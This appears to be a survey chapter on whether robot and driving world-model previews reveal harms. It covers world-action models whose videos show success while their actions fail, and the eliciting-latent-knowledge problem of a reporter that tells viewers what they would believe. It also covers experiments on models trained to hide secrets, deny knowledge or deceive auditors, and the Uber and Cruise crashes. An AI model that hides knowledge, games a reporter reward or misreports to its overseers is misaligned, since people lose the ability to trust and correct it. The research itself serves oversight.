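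| *World Models Need a Physical Registry*: choose from 10 | Cosmos 3 Nano with extra slots | Physics-IQ Verified | 36.0 | 40.3 |

The extra slots also affect the generator's output. Blanking out the forecast cut Cosmos 3 Nano's score from 36.0 to 16.8, well below that of the unmodified model. The same change lowered WAN 2.2's score by less than three points, so generators vary a lot in how much they rely on such a state.

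These methods could make a plan preview worse at warning of accidents. A low prediction error means a video resembles what the generator has learned, and accidents are rare in most training data. If one of 16 videos shows the towel catching fire, choosing the most typical video may well discard it. A safety preview might work better if it showed the worst of the plausible candidates, but these studies measured physical accuracy and didn't test for this.

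The largest improvement came from K2V, a system that hardly relies on the generator's physics. A language model plans how a scene will develop, an image editor draws the key moments, and WAN 2.2 fills in the motion between them. O'Mahony and colleagues report that K2V raised WAN 2.2's score from 32.2 to 55.0. A person can also inspect and correct the key images before the full video is generated, which would be useful for approving a plan.

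But K2V has a rule that could erase a hazard. If the last two key images differ by less than 4 grey levels on average, the system treats the scene as at rest and repeats the earlier image until the end, which stops the generator from inventing motion. Suppose the language model predicts that the towel will start to smoke, and the editor draws the smoke in the last image. If the smoke covers 2% of the frame and changes those pixels by 100 grey levels, the average changes by only 2, so the finished video would show the towel without smoke.

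## A robot whose preview video shows success while its actions fail

A world-action model can produce a clear, physically plausible video of a plan the robot will not carry out. World-action models are robot controllers that combine choosing actions with predicting future images. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note in *From World Models to World Action Models* that such a controller, unlike a world model, must generate the actions itself. Some designs generate a video first and then work out actions to match it, others generate both together, and some use video only during training.

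Let o be the current camera image, g the instruction, a the robot's actions and V the video. An ordinary world model samples

V from p(V | o, a)

while a world-action model that generates both together samples

(V, a) from p(V, a | o, g)

An ordinary world model takes the actions as input, so a different plan should produce a different video. A joint model generates both the actions and the video. In a perfect joint model the two would still match, because each training video shows what the recorded actions did. An imperfect one can generate a video of the robot succeeding alongside actions that fail.

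### Success on screen

In *Achieve What You Imagined*, Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch in Cosmos 3. They trained it on four tasks for a real robot arm: closing a laptop, putting a toy duck of a named colour in a basket, pushing a T-shaped block into position and nesting four cups.

At each of four points in training, the researchers collected 100 rollouts. For each rollout, Cosmos 3 generated a video and a series of actions, continuing from its own generated frames. The researchers gave the same actions and starting image to Ctrl-World, a separate model that predicts a video from actions. A classifier then judged from the last frame of each video whether the robot had finished the task.

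Cosmos 3's own videos showed success 18% of the time after 500 training steps and 50% of the time after 15,000. Ctrl-World predicted success for only 6% to 13% of the same action sequences throughout training, and the gap after 15,000 steps was 41 percentage points.

The 41-point gap is between two predictions, and Ctrl-World may underestimate success. On the real robot, Cosmos 3 succeeded in 43.4% of trials before any repair, far more than the 13% Ctrl-World predicted. The real robot gets new camera images as it works and can correct mistakes, which may explain some of the difference. So the gap doesn't measure how often the video would mislead someone watching a real robot.

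Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *EVO-WAM*, because they replayed Cosmos 3's actions in a simulator. Their automatic check, which uses a vision-language model, accepted 197 of 700 rollouts as showing a completed task. The actions failed in 63 of those 197 (32%). In a separate example, the video shows a stapler landing on a weighing scale, but in the simulator the gripper fails to pick up the stapler.

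The simulator's physics and the vision-language model's judgement both add some error. The check also rejected 503 rollouts, but the actions worked in 74 of them. Overall, knowing the check's result removes about 0.19 of the 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the actions will work.

### Why the video gets ahead of the actions

Qiao and colleagues describe the video as a goal-conditioned proposal. Given an open laptop and an instruction to close it, the model can show the obvious outcome, a closed laptop, without being able to generate the motion that pushes the lid. The gripper misses if its position is slightly off, even though a video with a similarly small error would still show success.

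The usual training method, in which these models learn by removing random noise from recorded actions and videos, may make this worse. *CtrlWAM* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding noise to a driving trajectory produces a different trajectory, which might leave the road, while adding noise to the video only makes the original drive grainy. The model therefore trains on pairs in which the actions have changed but the scene has not. The paper illustrates the danger with a drawing in which the video shows a car safely passing an obstacle while a small error in the trajectory steers it into a collision.

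The actions can also be insensitive to what the video shows. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, altered the predicted future inside two models whose actions could draw on it. Mixing in noise at up to half strength changed the actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the future frames changed them by 13% to 14% in unfamiliar conditions and cut the success rate by 24 to 32 percentage points. The models used the predicted future mostly for its order in time. Half-strength noise may leave intact much of the content a person checks in a preview, such as where the towel is, but the result is still a reason to doubt that the robot's actions depend on the details the viewer approved.

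### A preview of some other plan

Suppose someone tells the kitchen robot to put the hot pan on the counter. The video shows the pan landing clear of the towel, but the robot's actions will put it on the towel. The latent state behind the video may represent the pan's heat correctly, and the decoder may draw that state faithfully. But the sum of losses in the first section assumed a fixed plan, and here the video shows one plan while the harm comes from another.

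A model that took the robot's actual actions as input could show the pan landing on the towel, because the current image and the actions together contain the necessary information. A thermal camera or a better decoder wouldn't fix the preview.

No one has measured how often this mismatch hides a harm. Qiao and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both measured task success, not harm. A robot can fail to close a laptop without hurting anyone, or put a pan on the counter as instructed and set fire to a towel.

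Action-conditioned models are fallible too. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared videos from seven of them with recordings of a robot or a human hand performing the same actions. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the model shows it picking the fruit up. *MiraBench* (2026) calls this optimism bias and found it common regardless of the videos' visual quality. It suggests that because training data contain few failures, a model may learn what usually happens in a scene and make little use of the actions. In that case p(V | o, a) is close to p(V | o), and the preview again shows a typical plan. Duan and colleagues deliberately included failed or clumsy attempts, about 20% of the total, in their new robot training data so that models could learn what bad actions do.

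### Training the actions to match the video

Qiao and colleagues used the mismatch as a training signal. Cosmos 3 proposes a video and a chunk of actions, Ctrl-World predicts what those actions will do, and the actions earn a higher reward the more closely the two videos agree:

reward = −(1/H) Σₜ ‖Vₜ − Wₜ‖² / P

Here Vₜ and Wₜ are matching frames from Cosmos 3 and Ctrl-World, H is the number of frames compared, and P is the number of pixel values in each frame. A second term rewards a final predicted frame that looks like a picture of the finished job. The researchers froze both video predictors and updated only the action head, the part of Cosmos 3 that outputs actions, so the model could raise its reward only by changing its actions.

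| Job on the real robot | Demonstrations | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a laptop | 40 | 22% | 68% |
| Put a duck in a basket | 200 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a T-shaped block | 150 | 23% | 49% |
| Nest four cups | 100 | 33% | 83% |
| Average | | 43.4% | 75.1% |

The average was also higher than the 61.4% for π0.5, a strong robot controller trained on the same demonstrations. This gain has some value for safety, because a robot that does what its video shows is easier to supervise.

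It doesn't establish that the video would show a harm. The video predictor is unchanged, so it has learned nothing new about burning towels. Both predictors work from colour images, so if neither can infer that the pan is hot, their predictions can match perfectly and show no fire.

The reward also shares the weakness of the pixel losses described earlier, because a small spill changes it little. Lighting differences between two video models' outputs could easily change it more.

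Training against a learned predictor can go on too long. In a test on the laptop job, the reward kept rising, but the share of Ctrl-World's predictions that the classifier judged successful peaked after about 10 updates and then fell. Qiao and colleagues suspect that the new actions had moved outside the range that Ctrl-World could predict well.

A preview that closely matches what happens does not always mean the robot succeeded. In *Is the Future Compatible?*, Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) scored two world-action models on how closely their predicted futures matched what the robot's cameras later recorded. Successful runs scored higher on most tasks, but failed runs scored higher on some, such as turning on a tap, because the robot had stalled and a motionless scene is easy to predict. A pan forgotten on a lit hob would be easy to predict for the same reason.

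Developers can also look for a mismatch between the video and the actions before the robot moves. Zhou and colleagues trained a network to infer actions from a video, ran it on each generated video, and rejected the rollout if the inferred actions differed too much from the ones Cosmos 3 had proposed. This check rejected the stapler rollout. Among the 197 rollouts that had passed the visual check, it cut the number with failing actions from 63 to 15, but it also rejected 42 of the 134 that worked. Viewers could use a check like this to learn that the video doesn't match the plan, but not to learn what the plan will do.

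### Planning with no video at all

Generating video is slow, and many newer systems skip it while the robot is running. *Fast-WAM* (2026) trains on video but doesn't predict the future when it controls the robot. It stayed competitive with versions that do, and removing the video training hurt performance far more than skipping the prediction. Video seems to be useful mainly for teaching the network about the world.

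*Foresight Without Seeing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ForeWAM, which computes an internal forecast but doesn't render it as video. Its video network receives the current image and a set of slots for future moments, filled with random noise. The network processes them once, and a small action network takes the resulting internal states as input. On four real tabletop tasks, ForeWAM succeeded in 92.5% of trials and took 89 milliseconds per decision, compared with 50% and 556 milliseconds for Fast-WAM. Most of the time saved came from the smaller action network, since Fast-WAM doesn't generate video either.

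A person supervising either robot has no preview to watch unless someone adds a readout. Zhang and colleagues warn that latent features are harder to inspect than a video, and that it may be unclear whether the controller is using real information about the future or just features that correlate with the task.

Where the readout is attached also matters. In ForeWAM, the future slots can draw on the current image, the instruction and the robot's position, but not on the actions, which the system chooses afterwards. A probe on those slots could at best warn about what tends to happen when a robot gets this instruction in this scene. Cosmos 3's video has the same fault. To warn about the pan landing on the towel, the readout would also need the chosen actions. Fast-WAM has no future slots to probe, so the readout would have to do the forecasting itself.

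Switching the video back on may not help the viewer much. *SimWAM* (2026), a driving model, blocks its action network from reading future frames so that it can plan without generating them. An engineer could still generate a video to display, but the planned trajectory would not depend on it.

### Making driving video follow the trajectory

Developers of driving models have worked hard to make the two outputs agree. The basic difficulty is that a driving log contains video only of what the car did. If a model's plan turns where the recorded car went straight, the log has no footage of that turn to train on.

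*SimVTA* (Jing, Tian and colleagues, 2026) fills the gap with 3D reconstructions of real streets. The model proposes several trajectories, a simulator renders what the car's camera would record along the best of them, and the model trains on those matched videos. Its score on NAVSIM, a test of safety, progress and comfort, rose from 86.2 to 91.3, compared with 89.1 after training on trajectories alone. In one scene, the original model generated a vehicle that wasn't there, and the retrained model did not.

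But the simulator renders only trajectories that have passed a safety check and earned a high reward. This selection makes sense for teaching a car to drive well but is wrong for a preview, because this stage of training includes no matched videos of the trajectories that a viewer would most need to reject. The finished system also doesn't generate video in use.

*PhysWAM* (2026) generates depth images and the car's motion together, and checks both against laser measurements with a single geometric test. To address the noise problem, Peng and colleagues execute the noisy trajectory in a simulator and train on the video it would produce, although the model's target is still the original recorded drive.

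They measured agreement by estimating the car's path from each generated video and comparing it with the trajectory the model had planned. The average distance between the two was 6.2 metres for Cosmos 3 Nano as released. It was 0.538 metres after ordinary training on driving data and 0.513 metres with their full method, so nearly all of the improvement came from ordinary training.

The same network can run with the actions fixed, generating only the video. A plan preview needs this mode because the viewer wants to know what a particular trajectory will do. In this mode, the path in the video strayed from the commanded one by 0.98 metres on average and by 2.67 metres at the end of the 6.4-second forecast, enough to show a collision as a near miss. When the researchers replaced the recorded commands with braking, accelerating or swerving, the error grew with the size of the change.

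## The guarded diamond: a reporter that says what the viewer would believe

A person who doubts a preview video could instead put questions to a readout that answers from the predicted latent state. The readout might report that the towel will burn even when the video shows it intact. But if its trainers can see only the video, they may teach it to report whatever the video leads them to believe.

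*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, sets out this problem in a thought experiment about a guarded diamond. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the task of getting a model to report facts that its internal state contains but its usual output omits.

### A vault with a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the building's many devices, so an AI operates them. The AI's predictor uses the footage so far and a proposed plan to predict the footage that would follow. People rate how good this footage looks, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI carries out the plan with the best rating.

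Some plans end with a thief swapping the diamond for a fake, or putting up a screen that shows the camera a picture of the diamond. The predicted footage accurately shows what the camera will record, which looks like a safe diamond. The footage doesn't reveal the theft, even though the decoder hasn't blurred anything.

Choosing plans by their footage makes hidden thefts more common among the chosen plans. Suppose the AI considers 1,000 plans. In 900 of them the diamond visibly disappears, in 95 it stays safe, and in 5 it is stolen out of sight. Hidden thefts make up 0.5% of all plans but 5% of the 100 that look good.

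### Two reporters with the same training score

Christiano and colleagues consider adding a reporter, a readout that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To train it, people label simple scenarios in which they can be sure what happened. A weak AI chooses the actions in these scenarios, so any tampering is obvious. The researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice.

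Training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the predictor's state and puts them into human terms. For example, if the state lists what is at each point in space, the translator searches the list for the diamond. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the state and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Scenario | Footage | Diamond | Viewer's answer: still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
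|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: nobody enters | Diamond | Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: a thief takes it in full view | Empty pedestal | Gone | No | No | No |
| Training: a thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens | Crooked photo | Gone | No | No | No |
| New: a thief puts up a screen with a perfect picture | Diamond | Gone | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree on every training scenario, and more scenarios with labels from viewers would not separate them in the translator's favour. Write V for the footage, a for the actions and h for the viewer's judgement. Each training label is then

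y = h(V, a)

A perfect human simulator outputs h(V, a) for every scenario, so its training error is zero whatever scenarios the developers choose. The direct translator has zero error only if the footage never fools the viewers. If viewers labelled 10 of 1,000 training scenarios "yes" despite a hidden theft, the translator scores 99% and the simulator 100%.

A human simulator also recovers none of the information lost at the display. For a fixed plan, its answer R depends only on the footage, so

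I(Y; V, R) = I(Y; V)

Someone who has watched the footage learns nothing more about the harm by asking the reporter, but they might well feel reassured because the answer looks like independent confirmation.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They consider training methods that judge a system only by its answers and have no preference between systems that do equally well. If the labeller is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, such a method may produce a system that copies the labeller's judgement instead of reporting honestly. If the labeller makes mistakes in training and a system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system will copy those mistakes.

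The first theorem establishes that there is a risk, but not how large it is. Real training methods also tend to find some solutions more easily than others, and most proposed fixes are meant to make the translator the easier one to find.

### Making the translator easier to learn

The Alignment Research Center tests these proposals on paper. One researcher describes a training method, and another tries to describe a predictor for which it would fail. The researchers reject a method if they find a single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, because they want a method that would work for any future AI. A rejected method might still work on a kitchen robot.

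One proposal penalises complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about the world, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. Training would minimise

error + λ · C

where C measures the reporter's complexity and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If both reporters make no errors, the simpler one wins.

The penalty can fail because the translator's complexity depends on the predictor. Suppose simulating a person takes a million parameters. Translating a simple predictor's state might take 100,000, so the penalty favours the translator. But if a larger predictor represents the room as atoms, finding a diamond among them might take 10 million, and the penalty favours the simulator.

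Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalising computing time, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. But they could still imagine cases in which simulating a person would be quicker than translating.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes and $274,000 in awards. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. Two worlds can produce identical footage even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer for both worlds, while a direct translator distinguishes them.

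A reporter can earn this reward without revealing whether the diamond is safe. Suppose the footage would leave a person 90% sure that it is. The reporter can use an irrelevant digit of the predictor's state as a random number, answering "no" when the digit is 0 and "yes" otherwise. Its answers vary with the state and match the person's uncertainty, but they don't depend on where the diamond is.

Other entrants wanted the reporter's answers to be useful to a second AI, usually one that tries to reconstruct the predictor's state from them. Random answers would help that AI little. But the reporter could encode information in small choices of wording. If the developers fixed the wording, it could encode the information in its answers to questions that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The centre awarded prizes to proposals that blocked the simpler codes.

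Another idea was to train on a series of increasingly careful judges and extrapolate to a perfect one. The centre objected that a model could learn how each of these judges behaves and still answer badly for one it wasn't trained on.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*. They trained a language model to check a user's answers to single-digit sums. The model received a reward of 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and a reward of s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5, for agreeing with it. The prompt described how suggestible the judge was. In the test, it described a judge who wasn't suggestible at all, a case absent from training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without these descriptions. Six of the nine training runs worked well and three failed.

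The result is encouraging, but the training setup was easier than the vault would be. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more reward for rejecting a wrong answer than for agreeing with it, so it could learn which direction to extrapolate in. In the vault, if every judge in the series misses the perfect screen, no training example rewards the reporter for mentioning it.

### The predictor has to know

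This assumes that the predictor knows about the theft, meaning that its internal state contains the fact. Christiano and colleagues argue that it must register the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. They would count something as known if, among other things, a feature of the predictor's computation reliably tracks it and improves its predictions.

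That argument is stronger for the screen than for the diamond. Once a perfect screen is up, the footage looks the same whether or not the thief then takes the diamond, so a predictor trained only on footage may not learn to work out which happens. Asking whether the camera shows the real room is therefore safer, and Christiano and colleagues think a reliable answer would be enough to avoid plans that involve tampering.

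The earlier cases show how the premise can fail. The maze's encoder discarded the block, and the colour camera never recorded what was in the opaque bottle, so even a perfect reporter could not report the block or the bottle's contents.

Honesty doesn't help in such cases. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the system considers most probable. If most tilts don't spill, an honest system whose model can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones will answer "no" to "Will this spill?" for every bottle, including full ones. Asking for a probability might lead a cautious person to stop the robot, but it wouldn't identify the full bottle.

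### First experiments, in 2023

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into a short computer program. The program holds a list containing a diamond, and lines of code written for a robber and a protector change the list. Three automatic checks replace the cameras. They test how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one tampered program, the robber removes the diamond, but a rock of equal hardness remains and earlier lines have rigged the other two checks.

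Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the results of the checks. They then looked for ways to tell real diamonds from faked ones without labels showing which programs were tampered with. Four methods did much better than simple baselines, but worse than a probe trained on the true answers.

The other three datasets were harder. In one, a model read stories about an AI that had to earn a profit and sometimes deceived its auditors instead. Probes trained only on trustworthy stories tended to rank fake successes above real ones. That is worse than copying the auditors, which would have ranked the two equally. In another, the model had to judge whether a piece of code was correct, and no method improved much on the baselines. Even training on the true answers gave poor results, so the model may not have been able to tell which code was correct.

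In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made sure that their models knew the answers by training each one to answer correctly when the name Alice was in the prompt. They also trained each model to make a particular mistake when the name was Bob. For Bob, one model accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's.

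The training labels fit two descriptions, as the viewers' labels do in the vault. For Alice, the correct answer is also the one the model is about to give. A probe could have learned to track either, but in the middle layers it mostly kept tracking the correct answer when the name changed to Bob. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones. The 75% figure corresponds to ranking a true statement above a false one about 79% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

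A probe's accuracy depends on which layer it reads. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained only on honest contexts tracked the truth in middle layers but gave inverted answers in later ones. It recommends including known deceptive examples in a probe's training data where they exist. In the vault, these would be labelled examples of thefts that the camera missed.

### Models that keep a secret

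More recent experiments use language models that act on a secret but deny having it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds. One gives hints about a secret word without using the word. Another follows instructions encoded in Base64 but won't reveal them. The third tailors its advice to the user's gender but denies knowing it. On tasks that required the secret, these models did about as well as the original models given the secret in the prompt, so they did know it.

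A smaller language model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective techniques didn't require access to the model's internals. In one, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish it. Techniques of this type succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender, where random guessing would succeed 50% of the time, and for the encoded instructions, where the auditor had five guesses. They worked less well for the secret word.

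Readouts of the internal state helped too, but less. The same readouts gave almost no help on the original models, which confirms that they were detecting the planted secret. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a question without using its secret, so the state behind a refusal may not contain the secret. Readouts of a world model could have the same limitation. The model may have learned that hot pans burn towels, but a readout can find the burn only if the model computes it for the plan in question.

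Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something closer to the reporter in the vault. An activation oracle is a language model that answers plain-language questions about another model's internal state. The researchers insert a state v at a placeholder word in the oracle's prompt by adding it to the oracle's own state h at that point, scaled to the same size:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

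They trained the oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a text's sentiment and about the words just before or after a passage. None of the examples came from a model with a secret. On the secret-word models, an oracle still gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal states. The figures for the encoded instructions were 59% and 52%.

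*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that fail on particular concepts after further training. Such an oracle could leave a harm out of its answer even when the harm is present in the state and the question names it.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method similar to the contest proposals about helping a second AI. One copy of a language model describes an internal state in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

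Anthropic tested the method on a model with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. Auditors who had the descriptions identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, while auditors with other tools for reading internal states identified it in less than 3%. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and checks them by other means.

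| Study | Planted knowledge | Readout | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Correct answers to hard questions | Linear probe | 75% of the gap recovered | 0% for a probe that follows the wrong answers |
| Cywiński and colleagues | User's gender | Completing a prewritten opening | Over 90% | 50% by guessing |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Secret word | Activation oracle | 21% | 4% for the best earlier internal readout |
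| Karvonen and colleagues | Encoded instructions | Activation oracle | 59% | 52% for the best earlier internal readout |
| Anthropic | Hidden motivation | Written descriptions of internal states | 12–15% | Under 3% with other tools |

These results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the knowledge. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Auditors found it easier to audit models that had learned the behaviour from written documents than models that had learned it from demonstrations. Stronger training against confessing made auditing harder still. The most effective tools again worked from the outside, using other models to generate varied prompts.

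In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, texts for which the writer's age group, native language or historical period was on record, without planting anything. When asked about these facts, the model answered more accurately from written descriptions of its own internal states than from the text, for almost every wording of the question, so it had picked up facts that it didn't report when asked directly.

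With longer training, the descriptions became less useful for identifying historical periods, even as the reconstructions became more accurate. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace a useful fact in the description with one that helps more with reconstruction. For other facts, such as a writer's age, they suspect that the internal states contain little information. In both cases the fact is missing from the description, so a reader can't tell the two problems apart from the description alone.

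### From secret words to hot pans

Of these tests, the vault program is closest to a plan preview, because its model predicts what a set of measurements will show after a sequence of actions. The others involve facts about a text, a user or the model itself. None of them tested a reporter on a robot's predicted latent states.

The success rates also apply only to knowledge the model has. In most of these tests, the researchers planted a fact and checked that the model could use it. Nobody has done that for the harms a kitchen robot might cause. If a world model represented only half of those harms and a reporter detected 60% of the represented ones, the reporter would detect 30% of all the harms.

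These readouts start with a large advantage because they read language models. An activation oracle begins as a copy of the model it reads, or of that model's parent, so it already has similar internal states and a vocabulary for describing them. RoboJEPA's predictor outputs latent states, so a copy of it couldn't answer a question in words. There is also no obvious equivalent of writing "My secret is" for a model that outputs a video or a score. Developers would have to train a reporter on examples that pair latent states with words.

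The developers could base the answers in those examples on something better than a viewer's opinion. Undetectable thefts from the vault can't be labelled, but in a test kitchen the developers can put the pan on the towel and record whether the towel burns, much as the wax researchers took their labels from thermal images instead of colour video.

Measured labels distinguish a human simulator from a direct translator. Model B produced the same reassuring video for all 100 plans, so a human simulator would answer "no fire" every time and be wrong about the 10 harmful ones. A direct translator would be right about all 100, so ordinary training would favour it. This works only for harms that someone thought to measure, and the reporter must still generalise from the test kitchen to other people's homes.

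A world model may also be easier to read because nobody has trained it to hide anything. The score for secret words was low partly because the models were trained never to say them, whereas a kitchen robot's preview would omit heat because nobody trained the model to show it. But plans are still chosen by their footage, so a planner that searches widely enough could find harmful plans that the reporter also misses.

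The last difficulty is that the predictor may not organise the world as people do. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the AI use the same set of variables, while Christiano and colleagues regard a mismatch as a central obstacle. Even sensor data can be hard for people to interpret. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone streams its laser distance measurements to a person, who gets the same data as the drone but can't tell from the raw points what is in front of the drone.

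Developers could train a reporter to translate those points if they had enough scenes with known objects. Knowing what to ask for is harder when a predictor's state has no counterpart to an everyday idea such as "inside the box". V-JEPA 2's hidden ball was a mild case of this, because the predicted state held a trace of the ball but not in the form the encoder uses.

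## Two road crashes: Uber in Tempe, 2018, and Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

In two crashes on public roads, self-driving cars lost information about a harm, with serious results. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

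Both cars used modular software, in which one part turned sensor readings into a list of objects, another predicted where each object would go, and a third planned the car's path. Neither car had a world model with a single learned latent state, and neither crash depended on a person approving a preview. But the object list and the predicted paths served roughly the same purpose as a latent state, so it still makes sense to ask whether they held the information needed to predict the harm. Investigators could find much of the answer in the logs, because engineers had given the entries names such as "bicycle".

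### How Uber's software predicted a path

The fullest account of the Tempe crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The car was a Volvo with cameras, radars and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was driving itself along a mapped route at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

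The software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The class usually supplied a goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along that lane. The software predicted an object's path from this goal and the object's tracking history, meaning the places where the software had already detected it.

If an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software then assigned goals. It gave a newly classified bicycle in a lane the goal of moving along that lane. It gave an "other" object no goal and treated it as stationary. It also gave no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, so it never started from the assumption that they might be crossing. It could still predict a crossing from a person's speed, but only while it kept classifying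 them as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crosses the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the left lane |
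| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her class, it treated her as a new object with no history. When it kept a class long enough to build up some history, the goal it assigned her based on that class was wrong.

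### The path in the discarded positions

A rough calculation from the NTSB's measurements shows that her path wasn't hard to predict. When the radar first detected her, she was about 10 feet short of the lane to the car's left. 1.7 seconds later she had just entered that lane, so she was walking at about 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cross the 13.6-foot-wide lane in 2.3 seconds and reach the car's lane 1.6 seconds before impact. The log first records her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before impact.

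Extending a straight line through two of the pedestrian's earlier positions would therefore have predicted the danger 3.9 seconds before impact, but the software recognised it only 1.2 seconds before. According to the NTSB, full braking at any time between 3.9 and 2.0 seconds before impact would have stopped the car before it reached her.

The software did not represent her likely path. A preview made from its predictions would have shown something standing still, or a vehicle or bicycle travelling up the next lane, and a better display could not have corrected that. The sensors had supplied her positions, but the software lost that information between the object list and the prediction. V-JEPA 2 lost the hidden ball at roughly the same step, but here the cause was a rule the engineers had written.

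### One second without braking or warning

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected that a collision was imminent. For the next second, it did not brake in response or alert the operator.

Uber called this "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity), or braking that built up faster than a set limit. The software then held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or until the operator took over. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently.

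An alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact, when the one-second delay ended, so for most of the last 1.2 seconds the harm was represented but unreported. Even then, the software planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was designed not to brake hard if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

An earlier alert probably wouldn't have saved the pedestrian. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left, so an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have given her little more time than she had.

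The recorded speeds put the car about 73 feet from the point of impact when suppression began. Braking from that moment, within the software's own limits, would have cut the impact speed to between 30 and 35 mph, or to the low 20s with the faster build-up of braking that Uber later allowed. These rough figures ignore any delay in the brakes, but they suggest that the second of suppression made the crash worse without being its main cause, since the missing path had already used up 2.7 seconds.

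The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. The street lighting was good enough to give an attentive operator 2 to 4 seconds to respond.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted collision warning and automatic brakes, but Uber's system switched them off because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car's warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and its automatic brakes alone would have prevented the collision in 17 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse.

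### What Uber changed

Uber had addressed both the missing path and the delay by the time it returned to public roads in December 2018. The updated software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also dropped action suppression, which removed the delay, and allowed hard braking even when it would only make a crash less severe.

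Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking now stay on as well. They are a partly separate check that can act before Uber's software reaches a stable classification of an object. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. It reported that the new version would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is a good result, but it comes from one event that Uber's engineers knew well. The new version also contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the tracking history helped.

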